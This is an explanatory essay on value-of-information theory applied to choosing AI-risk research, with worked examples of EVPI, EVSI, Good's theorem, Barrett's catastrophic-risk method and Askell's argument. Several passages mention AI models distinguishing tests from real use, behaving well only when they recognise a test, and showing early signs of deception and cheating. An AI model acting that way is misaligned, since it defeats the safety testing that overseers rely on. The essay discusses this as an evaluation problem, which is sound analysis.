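# Value of information and the choice of AI-risk research: when to gather data and when to think

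## Research as a way to improve decisions about AI risk

Value of information (VOI) is the expected gain in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. Economists use it to judge whether a weather satellite is worth its cost, and doctors can use it to decide whether to order a test. It also applies to research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments have to make large choices long before the research is complete. Anyone with a million dollars or a year of work to spend in this field has to guess which project would most improve those choices, and VOI is a way to make that guess explicit.

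### What the risks are and who has to decide

General-purpose AI systems can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing software or answering scientific questions. "Advanced AI" means the most capable of these systems, present and future. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the risks of advanced AI into malicious use, systemic risks and malfunctions. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market, come from wide adoption. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

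How probable the severe cases are is a matter of open dispute. According to the first edition of the survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts think that large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism or humanity's loss of control over AI are decades away, while others expect severe dangers to public safety within a few years. They also read the existing evidence differently. Meanwhile several kinds of people have to act:

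- A funder, such as a foundation or a public research agency, has to choose which safety work to pay for. A grant for better tests of dangerous capabilities is money that does not go to studying how models work inside.
- A laboratory with a newly trained model has to decide whether to release it, delay it or add safeguards first. Several developers faced this in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices build biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.
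- The laboratory may also have to decide whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a user needs in order to run the model independently. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
- A government has to decide whether to regulate now or wait for better evidence.
- An individual researcher has to pick a question, often for years at a time.

In the 2026 survey, Bengio and his co-writers call the government's choice the "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects comes in slowly, so early rules may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. The other decision-makers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each could learn more before choosing, but that would cost money or delay the decision.

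### Credence, expected value and what a forecast is worth

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. One careful person may have a credence of 0.02 that humanity will lose control of AI this century and another a credence of 0.3, without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

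Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Kuwayama and Aldy (2022), in *Value of Science 203*, an explainer for the research institute Resources for the Future, calculate it for a school planning an outdoor fundraiser. The event costs $1,000 and, if the weather is dry, brings in $2,000 in sales, for a profit of $1,000. If it rains, the school has to cancel and loses the $1,000 it spent. With a 20% chance of rain, the school has an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000, so the expected value is a gain of $600. On these figures, the school should go ahead.

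Now suppose that the school could find out for certain, before spending anything, whether it will rain. It would go ahead as planned if the day was going to be dry, and stay at home and keep its $1,000 if not. The forecast would save $1,000 two times in ten, so it is worth $200 on average. This is its VOI, and the most the school should pay for it.

Now suppose the school has already spent the $1,000 and cannot get it back. The forecast is as accurate as before and the organisers learn just as much from it, but its value falls to zero because they can no longer act on it.

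Or suppose the school still has its money, but the forecast is so vague that even the worst result would raise the chance of rain only to 40%. At 40%, the fundraiser still makes $200 on average, so the school will go ahead whatever the forecast is. The forecast is therefore worth nothing to the organisers, even though it might double their estimate of the chance of rain.

Information has decision value only if some possible result would change what someone does, but that result can be unlikely. The perfect forecast leaves the school's plan unchanged on eight days in ten, and all of its value comes from the other two. Likewise, a safety test that will very probably confirm a laboratory's plan to release a model can be worth a great deal if the unlikely result would stop a release that would otherwise have done serious harm.

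Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, gives three principles of the value of information, the first of which is that people must be able to act on the information. Kuwayama uses the example of a system that accurately predicts asteroid impacts. The system would remove a large uncertainty about a potential disaster, but it would bring society no significant benefit if nobody could deflect the asteroid or take any other effective action. High stakes and great uncertainty, both common in AI risk, are therefore not enough to make a question worth researching.

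In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) used data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients in Burkina Faso to work out when a nurse should test a feverish patient for malaria. For each group of patients, they calculated the range of malaria probabilities in which a test result could change the nurse's decision. Below that range, she should neither test nor treat. Above it, she should treat without testing, because treatment would be the safer choice even after a negative result.

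For children under five in the rainy season, the probability that malaria caused the fever was about 63%, far above the 3.2% top of the band in which testing is worthwhile. Malaria is so dangerous to small children, and the drug so safe, that the nurse should treat them without testing. For older children and adults in the dry season, the probability was 1.7%, just below the bottom of their band at 1.8%, so she should neither test nor treat. In the rainy season, the probability for that age group was 25.1%, well inside a band from 3% to 60.9%, so the test was worth doing. These bands count only deaths, and once Bisoffi and his co-workers included the price of the test and the drugs, testing was no longer worthwhile for that group either. The test is nearly the same for every patient, so its value varies mainly with what the nurse would do without it.

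Bisoffi's group also mention earlier work which found that health workers often treated patients for malaria despite a negative test result, so a test that could have changed the decision did not. Similarly, an AI laboratory that would release its model whatever the safety tests showed gains nothing from them in deciding whether to release it, although a regulator or a rival might still act on the results.

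A common reply is that research has worth beyond any decision people can name in advance. Kuwayama grants that new understanding may have scientific value even when no decision depends on it, and research often helps with choices that nobody foresaw. The requirement still applies, but the decision is further off and harder to describe. A funder who relies on this argument should at least be able to sketch what kind of decision it might be.

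Kuwayama considers the claim "An improved forecast can help inform water quality management" too vague to value. A usable version names the people and the action, such as a better forecast of toxic algae that would let beach managers at Utah Lake warn visitors in time. Specifying the decision let analysts measure the benefit. Satellite data led the managers to close the lake seven days earlier than they would have otherwise, and 400 fewer people had symptoms of illness. In AI safety, the claim that a project "will improve our understanding of deceptive models" would be similarly vague. A usable version would be that if the project finds a certain kind of concealment in a model, a certain laboratory will hold the model back.

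### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The school's 20% chance of rain is well supported. Forecasters have records of many days and can check how often it rained when they gave that figure, and two forecasters with the same records will roughly agree. The odds are even clearer for lotteries and dice. These are all cases of ordinary risk, in which people know the odds but not the outcome.

The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the list of possible outcomes. The definition also covers disagreement about how much each outcome matters. A "model" here is an account of how actions lead to consequences, and it can fail even when the arithmetic is careful. Most of the studies that forecast traffic for the Channel Tunnel left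 out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after opening in 1994, the tunnel still had not carried the predicted number of passengers. More accurate probabilities for the outcomes the forecasters considered would not have helped much, because the problem was the factors they had left out.

AI risk has all of these features. Experts disagree about the probabilities, since some think severe dangers are years away and others think they are decades away. They also lack a shared model. Bengio and his co-writers think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The list of outcomes may also be incomplete, and nobody can assign a probability to an outcome no one has thought of.

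Kuwayama and Aldy point out that the value of information depends on the beliefs of the person who would use it, and that someone already certain of the answer will see no value in checking, even if they are wrong. A funder who is sure that humanity cannot lose control of AI will place no value on research into loss of control. Neither will a funder who is equally sure that it will happen and that no finding could change the right response. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about which research is worth doing before any of it begins, and a formula cannot resolve that disagreement.

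### Two ways of learning

Research can inform a decision with or without new observations. Data collection is research that gathers new observations from sources such as measurements, experiments, trials and historical datasets. Conceptual analysis is research that improves conclusions by reasoning alone, for example by clarifying definitions, testing arguments and finding overlooked considerations.

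One problem in AI safety shows how both gathering data and reasoning can inform a decision. Bengio et al. report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A team could collect data on this by running a model through many test scenarios and ordinary tasks and counting how often it tells the two apart. Someone else could reason about what follows if a model can do this. One implication is that good behaviour in a test says less about behaviour outside it, since the model might behave well only when it recognises a test. That argument needs no new experiment, yet it could change a release decision as surely as a measurement could, because it changes how much a laboratory should trust the test results it already has.

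*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) divides reasoning into selecting relevant information and integrating it into a coherent picture. Data collection gives people more to select from, and much of conceptual analysis is integration. Pilditch adds that each new item makes integration harder, because the reasoner has to fit it together with every other item, and that people make systematic errors in integration even when they have all the information they need. If he is right, a field that gathers data quickly may need more conceptual analysis as a result.

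Most projects combine gathering data with conceptual work. For example, researchers testing whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon must first decide who counts as a novice and how much help counts as meaningful. After the tests, they must judge what success on a written or laboratory exercise implies about an attacker who must also obtain materials and equipment. Bengio's team describe the strength of those material barriers as difficult to assess.

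The balance can also shift over time. Yoshua Bengio, the survey's chair, said in a February 2026 interview with Transformer, a publication that covers AI, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer pointed to early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances. People had reasoned their way to such worries before they had systems to check them on. Other worries still rest largely on theory and modelling, particularly those about systems that do not yet exist.

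Anyone who wants to use VOI to allocate a research budget therefore has to answer three questions. How can VOI rank research projects when people dispute the probabilities it uses? Which questions about AI risk can be answered by gathering data, and which by thinking? Why are the returns from different areas of research so hard to compare, when a capability test may change a single release within weeks and an argument may redirect a whole field ten years later, or change nothing?

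## How the value of information is calculated and what makes it high

A funder choosing between AI-risk programmes can value research the same way the school valued its rain forecast. Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A develops safeguards for the kind of system laboratories build now, so it does most of its good if advanced AI comes soon. Programme B trains researchers who will need a decade to become useful, so it does most of its good if advanced AI comes late. The payoffs are hypothetical, and a "unit" is whatever measure of benefit the foundation prefers.

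| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 |
| Programme B | 3 | 8 |

With a credence of 50% in "soon", the foundation expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 units from A and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 units from B. If it had to choose today, it should choose A, but the expected advantage is only 0.5 units.

### Perfect information as a ceiling

Suppose that an adviser who is always right offers to tell the foundation when advanced AI will come. Ronald Howard of Stanford University called such an adviser a clairvoyant in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He wanted to know how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid.

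The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the VOI of learning the true answer for certain. To find it, take the best option in each possible state of the world and average those best values, using the credences as weights. Then subtract the value of the best choice without the answer:

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Here s is a state of the world, a is an option, P(s) is the credence in s, and U(a, s) is the value of a if s is the true state. Σ means "add up all of these" and max means "take the largest".

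Once it has the answer, the foundation picks A if AI is coming soon and B if it is coming late, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 units. Without the answer it averages 6, so the EVPI is 3. The whole gain comes from the "late" half of the cases, where the foundation gets 8 units from B instead of 2 from A.

No study of when AI will come, however well designed, can be worth more than 3 units to this decision. The foundation can therefore use EVPI as a screen and turn down any project that costs more than 3 units without estimating how accurate it would be. A project that costs less may still be worthless, as the next calculation shows.

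### Studies that can mislead

Real studies are sometimes wrong. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the VOI of a study that may give a misleading result. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how to value an experiment before anyone runs it, which they called preposterior analysis. The analyst goes through the possible results one at a time, finds the best option after each, and then averages the values of those options according to how probable each result is. In symbols, with k for a result and P(s | k) for the credence in a state after seeing that result:

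EVSI = Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | k) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Suppose a study of AI timelines gives the correct answer 75% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The foundation starts with 50% credence in "soon", so it thinks the two results are equally likely. A "soon" result would raise that credence to 75%, making A worth 8 units and B 4.25, so the foundation would choose A. A "late" result would lower it to 25%, making A worth 4 units and B 6.75, so the foundation would choose B. The average value of these choices is 7.375 units. Without the study the foundation would expect 6 units, so the EVSI is 1.375, less than half of the EVPI.

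The study matters only because a "late" result moves the foundation from A to B. In 37.5% of cases that move is right and gains 6 units, which adds 2.25 to the average. In another 12.5% the result is wrong, AI comes soon, and the move loses 7 units, so these errors lower the average by 0.875.

At a credence of 90% that AI comes soon, A is worth 9.2 units and B only 3.5. A "late" result from the same study would lower the credence to 75%, where A still beats B by 8 to 4.25, and a "soon" result would only strengthen the case for A. Neither result changes the choice, so the EVSI is zero. The EVPI is still 0.6, because perfect information would move the foundation to B in the one case in ten where AI comes late. A study would have to be right more than about 91% of the time to be worth anything to this foundation.

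| Credence in "soon" | Value of A | Value of B | EVPI | EVSI of the 75% study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.525 |
| 50% | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.375 |
| 70% | 7.6 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The study has some value for anyone whose credence is between about 22% and 72%, and for no one else. Bisoffi and colleagues found the same pattern for malaria tests.

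The EVPI is highest at a credence of about 46%, where A and B are worth the same. This is close to 50% only because of the particular payoffs. If A were worth 100 units in the "soon" case, the two programmes would tie at a credence of about 6%, and perfect information would be worth most to a funder who thought that "soon" was quite unlikely. It is better to look for research questions where the options are nearly tied and a wrong choice would lose a lot of value. People often focus instead on the questions they are least sure about.

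Raiffa and Schlaifer thought the decision-maker must begin with "a purely intuitive selection" of options that deserve a closer look, and should use formal methods only where they seem likely to be worth the effort. They did not expect these methods to find the best of all possible courses of action. The foundation's table includes only A and B, so it leaves out the value a study would have if it led someone to think of a better programme.

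### Good's theorem

The EVSI in the table falls to zero but never below it. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. If evidence costs nothing, looking at it before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes Ayer's example of someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor can work out the probability of a win from the fact that the champion jockey will ride, or from that fact and many others. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good replied that the bettor can expect to choose better by using the second. Torsell finds a closely related earlier argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina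 Hosiasson. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a proof in the 1920s, which was published decades after his death as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

The foundation's example contains every step of the proof. Using the 50% credence and the 75% study, we can split each programme's expected value by the study's result. There is a 37.5% chance that AI comes soon and the study correctly gives "soon", and a 12.5% chance that AI comes late but the study wrongly gives "soon". Programme A's entry in the "soon" column is therefore 0.375 × 10 + 0.125 × 2 = 4 units. The other cells are calculated in the same way.

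| | "Soon" result | "Late" result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Programme B | 2.125 | 3.375 | 5.5 |

If the foundation decides without the study, it has to take a whole row, and the better row gives it 6. If it waits for the result, it can take the best cell in each column, which gives it 4 + 3.375 = 7.375. This can never do worse than taking a whole row, because the foundation could still pick the same row in every column.

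The general proof has three steps:

1. Write f(a, k) for the cell of option a and result k, so that f(a, k) = Σₛ P(s) · P(k | s) · U(a, s). For any state, the probabilities of the possible results add up to one. The value of deciding now is therefore the best row total, maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).
2. The value of deciding after the study is Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | k) · U(a, s). By Bayes's theorem, P(k) · P(s | k) equals P(s) · P(k | s), so this is the sum of the best cells, Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k).
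3. A sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, so Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

The difference between the two sides is the EVSI. It is zero only when one option is best in every column, as happened at 90%.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to tax policy. Suppose the United States government wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. The state-by-state scheme yields at least as much income in every state as any national regime would, so it yields at least as much in total.

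The theorem concerns averages. The study still misleads the foundation into a bad switch one time in eight, and the foundation would then have done better never to have seen it. The proof also depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, brings into the open:

- The agent has a precise credence in each state and a precise value for each outcome, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Here "expected value" means the kind used above, where the agent weights each state by its credence in that state and does not treat its own choice as evidence about which state is the true one.
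- The evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow take this to exclude costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- Looking does not change the situation or the options. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
- The agent is certain that it will update correctly on what it learns and will then choose the best option. A laboratory that expects commercial pressure to make it explain away a bad test result does not satisfy this condition.
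- Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the agent will know which one.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxed the last condition slightly by showing that the theorem still holds when the evidence makes a result more probable without making it certain. Several of the other conditions are open to dispute, especially the requirement of precise credences, and the theorem can fail without them.

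When the assumptions hold, the only reason to refuse relevant evidence is its cost, so the cost of research needs as much attention as its benefit.

### High stakes and a single budget

Higher stakes raise the value of research and action in the same proportion, so the fact that advanced AI could be catastrophic does not by itself make research on it worth paying for. In the two-programme example, multiplying every payoff by 100 raises the EVSI from 1.375 to 137.5 units, but it also raises the value of programme A from 6 to 600. Each dollar spent on the study is taken from a programme that is now a hundred times more valuable, so the balance between research and action does not change.

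The calculation is simple if returns are linear, meaning that half the money does half the good. Let x be the share of the budget spent on the study. The foundation breaks even when (1 − x) × 7.375 = 6, which gives x = 18.6%. With the larger payoffs, the equation is (1 − x) × 737.5 = 600, and x is still 18.6%. The foundation could spend up to one third of its budget on a clairvoyant before losing out, again regardless of the stakes.

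The stakes affect how much research is worth buying when the money would otherwise go to an unrelated purpose. Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, modelled a person who pays for each piece of evidence before deciding whether a claim is true. That person should collect only a little evidence unless the loss from a wrong conclusion is much larger than the price of the evidence. If the loss grows a hundredfold and the price stays the same, more evidence becomes worth buying. This roughly describes the position of a government that could fund more AI research by cutting spending on roads, but not that of a foundation that has already set aside a fixed sum for AI risk.

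A study is worth more when it informs a larger budget, but it may cost $1 million whether its reader goes on to allocate $2 million or $200 million. At a value of 18.6% of the budget, this study is worth buying for a foundation with more than about $5.4 million to spend, including the cost of the study. If the results are public and ten foundations face the same choice with the same credences, their combined budget determines whether the study is worth buying. Each foundation might decline to pay for it alone, even if it is worth the cost to the group.

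Linear returns are also a special case, because the first million dollars in a field usually does more good than the tenth. If a programme's benefit grew with the square root of its funding, four times the money would do twice the good. The study would then be worth up to about 34% of the budget if the foundation still put the rest into one programme. The last dollars spent on action would do less good, so the foundation would give up less by spending them on research.

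All these figures assume that the programme loses nothing by waiting for the result and that no other study is under way. In practice, waiting does set the programme back, and the value of one study can depend on what others find.

### Barrett's version for global catastrophes

The foundation could measure benefits in arbitrary units because both of its programmes used the same ones. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, found a way to work out how many dollars to spend on research into global catastrophic risks (GCRs) without putting a dollar value on preventing a catastrophe. A GCR is the risk of an event that could seriously harm or destroy human civilisation worldwide.

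Analysts usually convert deaths into money with a "value of statistical life", which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. Howard and Matheson endorse a money value for an individual facing a small probability of death, but Barrett doubts that such a value can be applied to the possible end of civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, and VOI estimates based on them would vary just as widely. Analysts would also have to predict how survivors would behave and how much damage societies could absorb before collapsing.

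Barrett therefore measures how much each option reduces the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. He counts an event as a global catastrophe only if it passes a severity threshold, and he gives all such events the same weight. The value of avoiding a catastrophe is then a common factor in every option, so it cancels out when he compares them. In the same way, multiplying all payoffs by 100 did not affect the foundation's choice.

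To put a price on research, Barrett asks how much it could cost before the decision-maker would have done just as well without it. Let Rᵇ be the risk reduction from the option that looks best before the research, and Cᵇ its cost. Let Rᵃ and Cᵃ be the same quantities for the option that looks best afterwards, and w the amount spent on research. The letters b and a stand for "before" and "after" and are not powers. At the break-even point, Rᵇ / Cᵇ = Rᵃ / (Cᵃ + w). Solving for w and averaging over the possible findings gives Barrett's formula, apart from small changes of notation:

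Value of research = E[ Cᵇ × Rᵃ / Rᵇ − Cᵃ ]

E means the expected value. When the research would remove all uncertainty, Barrett calls the result the cost-effectiveness-based EVPI.

If A and B in the two-programme example both cost C, the 75% study raises the expected benefit from 6 to 7.375 units, so the formula gives it a value of C × 7.375 / 6 − C, or about 22.9% of C. This agrees with the earlier 18.6%, because an extra 22.9% on top of the programme's cost is 18.6% of the total. Barrett's rule is another way to write the single-budget comparison, and neither depends on the size of the stakes.

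To illustrate the method, Barrett modelled two ways of reducing the risk from asteroids and comets. One was to track bright objects and deflect any that were heading for Earth, at $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in all. The other was to store a year's food for 7 billion people at about $0.70 per person per day, which comes to $1.8 trillion. The risks were these:

- Bright objects at least 1 km across that astronomers have not yet found. Barrett put the chance of an impact at about one in 2 million a year, give or take a factor of two.
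- Dark comets, which telescopes may not pick up until they are already on their way. He allowed anything from no risk to about eight times his central figure for all bright asteroids of that size, found and unfound.
- Nuclear war on a catastrophic scale, with a most likely probability of one in 10,000 a year and a maximum of one in 1,000.

Tracking would reduce only the risk from bright objects, by between 10% and 90%. Stored food would reduce all three risks by an amount in the same range, since people would need it after any disaster that ruined harvests. Barrett ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges, once with nuclear war in the analysis and once without.

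| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction per dollar, tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Risk reduction per dollar, food | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Probability that food is the better buy | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Leaving out nuclear war changes the decision from food to tracking and cuts the value of perfect information to a fifth of what it was, although nothing about asteroids has changed. Someone who valued asteroid research by considering only asteroids would therefore choose the wrong programme and the wrong research budget. Barrett concludes that analysts should assess all the major risks together. He suggests starting with a rough model that covers them all, then using VOI calculations to decide where to add detail.

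The $400 million is a strange result because, without nuclear war, tracking is almost certainly the better buy, and perfect information would change the choice only about once in a thousand runs. Barrett writes that research can have value even when the best option will probably stay the same, but by the usual definition of VOI this requires some chance of a switch. If all the value comes from switches, the $400 million is an average over 10,000 runs, with a gain of roughly $400 billion in each of about ten runs and nothing in the rest. Gains that large are possible only because Barrett sets no limit on the budget, so the decision-maker can go from a $7.5 billion programme to a $1.8 trillion one whenever the second offers more risk reduction per dollar. He describes the model as notional, and neither of his VOI figures should be taken as the true value of asteroid research. The effect of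 scope is the part that carries over to AI.

Barrett lists AI among the global risks of the future but does not model it. He notes that a set of scenarios, each with its own probability, may suit a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI better than a severity threshold. His other simplifications would also cause problems for AI. He treats risks as independent except where the model links them, keeps their probabilities constant over time, and assumes one decision-maker with ample money, though he admits that in reality many organisations share the responsibility and have other goals. He also needs a starting range for every probability. He could base the range for asteroids on crater records and sky surveys, but advanced AI has no equivalent of either.

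### Whether to test the option with weaker evidence

The EVSI depends on how far a study might move a credence, and some credences move more easily than others. Askell applied this to how donors should choose in a 2017 talk, *The Moral Value of Information*, which she later developed into the chapter *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019). She began with a worry that the charity evaluator GiveWell published in 2016. Suppose a person can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. On that guess, the donation has the higher expected value. Many people respond by giving extra credit to options with strong evidence. Askell argues that, at equal expected value, a donor should instead favour the option with weaker evidence.

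Her argument relies on resilience, which is how little a credence is expected to move when relevant new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads about half the time in a million flips, and another coin, which might be biased either way, has never been flipped. The right credence that the next flip will be heads is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads five times in a row, someone who began by treating every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely should raise their credence in heads on its next flip from 50% to about 86%. For the tested coin, the same five heads should make no noticeable difference. A credence can also be resilient without testing. If the untested coin came from a bag of ordinary coins, the 50% would be fairly resilient from the start.

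The argument goes as follows:

1. Expected value is a sound way to estimate the direct benefit of an option, if the estimate already allows for weak evidence. After one spectacular trial of a new drug, a doctor who knows that most new drugs fail should expect something much more modest.
2. A credence that rests on little evidence usually has low resilience.
3. New evidence is likely to move a credence of low resilience further, so it is worth more.
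4. If two options have the same direct benefit, the one that yields more valuable information is better overall.
5. A donor should therefore prefer the option with weaker evidence, at least until they have learned how good it is.

Askell illustrates this with two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart. Drugs A and B cost $100 each. Each gives ten more years of life to patients with one of the diseases and nothing to patients with the other, so either drug adds five years on average. Drug C also costs $100 and works equally well on both diseases, but has been through only one trial. It has a 50% chance of giving every patient two more years and a 50% chance of giving every patient ten, for an average of six.

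A doctor going by expected value prescribes C. Suppose a $5,000 trial would settle which kind of drug C is. If C turns out to be the two-year kind, the doctor goes back to A or B and each later patient gains three years. The chance of this is 50%, so the trial adds 1.5 years per patient on average. Askell says the trial pays for itself if there are more than 2,000 patients.

Askell's figures give a break-even point of about 200 patients. The $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 treatments with drug C, worth 300 years of life, and the trial gains 1.5 years per patient, so it takes 200 patients to make up the difference. A fixed budget leads to the same answer. With $25,000, the doctor could treat 250 patients without a trial and gain 1,500 years. If she paid for the trial, she could treat 200 patients at an average gain of 7.5 years each, which is also 1,500 years. A break-even point of 2,000 patients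 would fit a trial that cost $50,000, so a zero may have been left out. The correction strengthens Askell's case, because the trial is worth running if there are a tenth as many patients to treat as she thought it needed.

In another of her examples, a new $60 test can tell the two diseases apart. With the right drug, each patient then gains ten years for $160, or 0.0625 years per dollar, slightly more than the 0.06 for drug C without the test. If the test cost $70, testing would gain fewer years per dollar than drug C, even though the test is always right and always determines the treatment.

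The fourth premise leaves out the difference between funding something and learning from it. Askell distinguishes a donor who gives $100 to a charity for the good it will do from one who gives $100 to find out how much good it does. The second donor needs someone to measure the results and a later decision that the results can inform. Programme B trains people for a decade, so if advanced AI came in five years, the foundation would have funded a programme with weak evidence behind it and received no new evidence in time to use it.

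The larger problem is that the third premise infers the value of a change in credence from its size. In the earlier example of the foundation with a 90% credence in "soon", a "late" result would lower that credence by 15 percentage points but have no value, because it would not change the foundation's decision.

Testing the less-studied of two options can be worthless even when they have equal expected value. Suppose the foundation's credence is back at 50%, so programme A is worth 6 units, and it receives two new proposals. Proposal X has been studied by everyone and is worth 5 units. Proposal Y has been studied by nobody and is equally likely to be worth 4.5 or 5.5. Their expected values are the same, and the credence about Y is as fragile as the one about the untested coin, so by Askell's reasoning the foundation should test Y. But it will fund A whatever it learns about Y, so even a perfect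 test is worth nothing. If Y were equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 9, its expected value would still be 5, but a perfect test would be worth 1.5 units, because half the time it would show that Y is better than A.

Askell's conclusion holds when the tied options are also the best ones available. If the foundation had only X and Y to choose from, any news about Y would break the tie, and a perfect test would be worth 0.25 units even with the narrow range. Exact ties at the top are rare, though, and the further an option falls behind the leader, the more a test must be able to change its estimate to be worth anything. Askell "tentatively" recommends something milder than her argument, that funders explicitly count the value of information when they assess an option. That advice holds in all of these cases, provided that funders calculate the value by considering what they would do after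 each result.

Estimates of how much harm a loss of control would do are among the least resilient in AI risk, but a fragile estimate is not always worth improving. If greater harm would make programmes A and B more valuable in the same proportion, learning the answer would be like multiplying every payoff by 100, and the foundation would still fund the same programme. The same finding could be worth a great deal to a government deciding how to divide its money between AI and pandemics.

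## What deep uncertainty does to the calculation

The foundation in the two-programme example could state how probable early AI was, what each programme would achieve and how often the study would be right. On real questions about AI risk, people dispute all of these figures, and nobody can be sure that the table covers every possibility. Disputed probabilities are the easiest of these problems to handle, because a study can be worth its price across a wide range of them. Disputed models are harder to handle, and unlisted possibilities are the hardest.

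### Disputed probabilities

Suppose the foundation consults several experts, whose credences that AI comes soon range from 20% to 90%. They agree about the payoffs and that the timelines study gives the right answer 75% of the time.

| Credence in "soon" | Better programme | EVSI of the 75% study |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | B | 0 |
| 30% | B | 0.525 |
| 40% | B | 1.2 |
| 46% | Nearly tied | 1.6 |
| 50% | A | 1.375 |
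| 60% | A | 0.75 |
| 70% | A | 0.125 |
| 80% | A | 0 |
| 90% | A | 0 |

Suppose a rival project at the same price would add 0.5 units to whichever programme the foundation funds. The timelines study is the better choice if the credence lies between about 30% and 64%, and the rival is better otherwise. Two experts with credences of 60% and 70% would therefore rank the projects differently, and neither could show that the other's credence was wrong.

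The foundation could average the experts' credences. If it gives equal weight to one expert at 20% and one at 90%, its own credence is 55% and the study is worth about 1.06 units, although both experts think the study is worthless. No result would change which programme either expert would fund, but they would fund different ones, and the study helps the foundation decide whom to follow. Before dropping a study because every expert thinks it pointless, a funder should check that the experts would all fund the same programme.

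Equal weights are also hard to defend, but here they do not have to be exact. The study has some value as long as the expert at 90% gets between about 3% and 74% of the weight.

### Evidence that widens a credence

Some philosophers think that a person with no good reason to choose between 20% and 90% should not choose, and can instead hold an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, compare this set to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. If the foundation's credence is the whole range from 20% to 90%, some members favour A and others B, and the value of the study ranges from zero to 1.6 units.

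Good's theorem, under which free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice, assumes a precise credence. Bradley and Steele use a coin and two urns to show what can go wrong without one. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it.

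If X holds k black marbles, Y holds 10 − k, so the chance of drawing black is ½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10. This equals 50% whatever k is, so everyone on the committee agrees on 50%. If they then learn that the coin selected X, the chance of black becomes k/10, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the coin selected Y would have the same effect. Philosophers call it dilation when evidence turns a precise credence into an imprecise one or widens an already imprecise one.

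A safety test could do the same. Suppose a laboratory is 50% confident that its new model is dangerous, and gives it a 50% chance of passing a test. The laboratory has no idea whether dangerous models pass more often than safe ones, because a dangerous model might recognise the test and behave well. Either result could then leave the laboratory with any credence from 0% to 100% that the model is dangerous.

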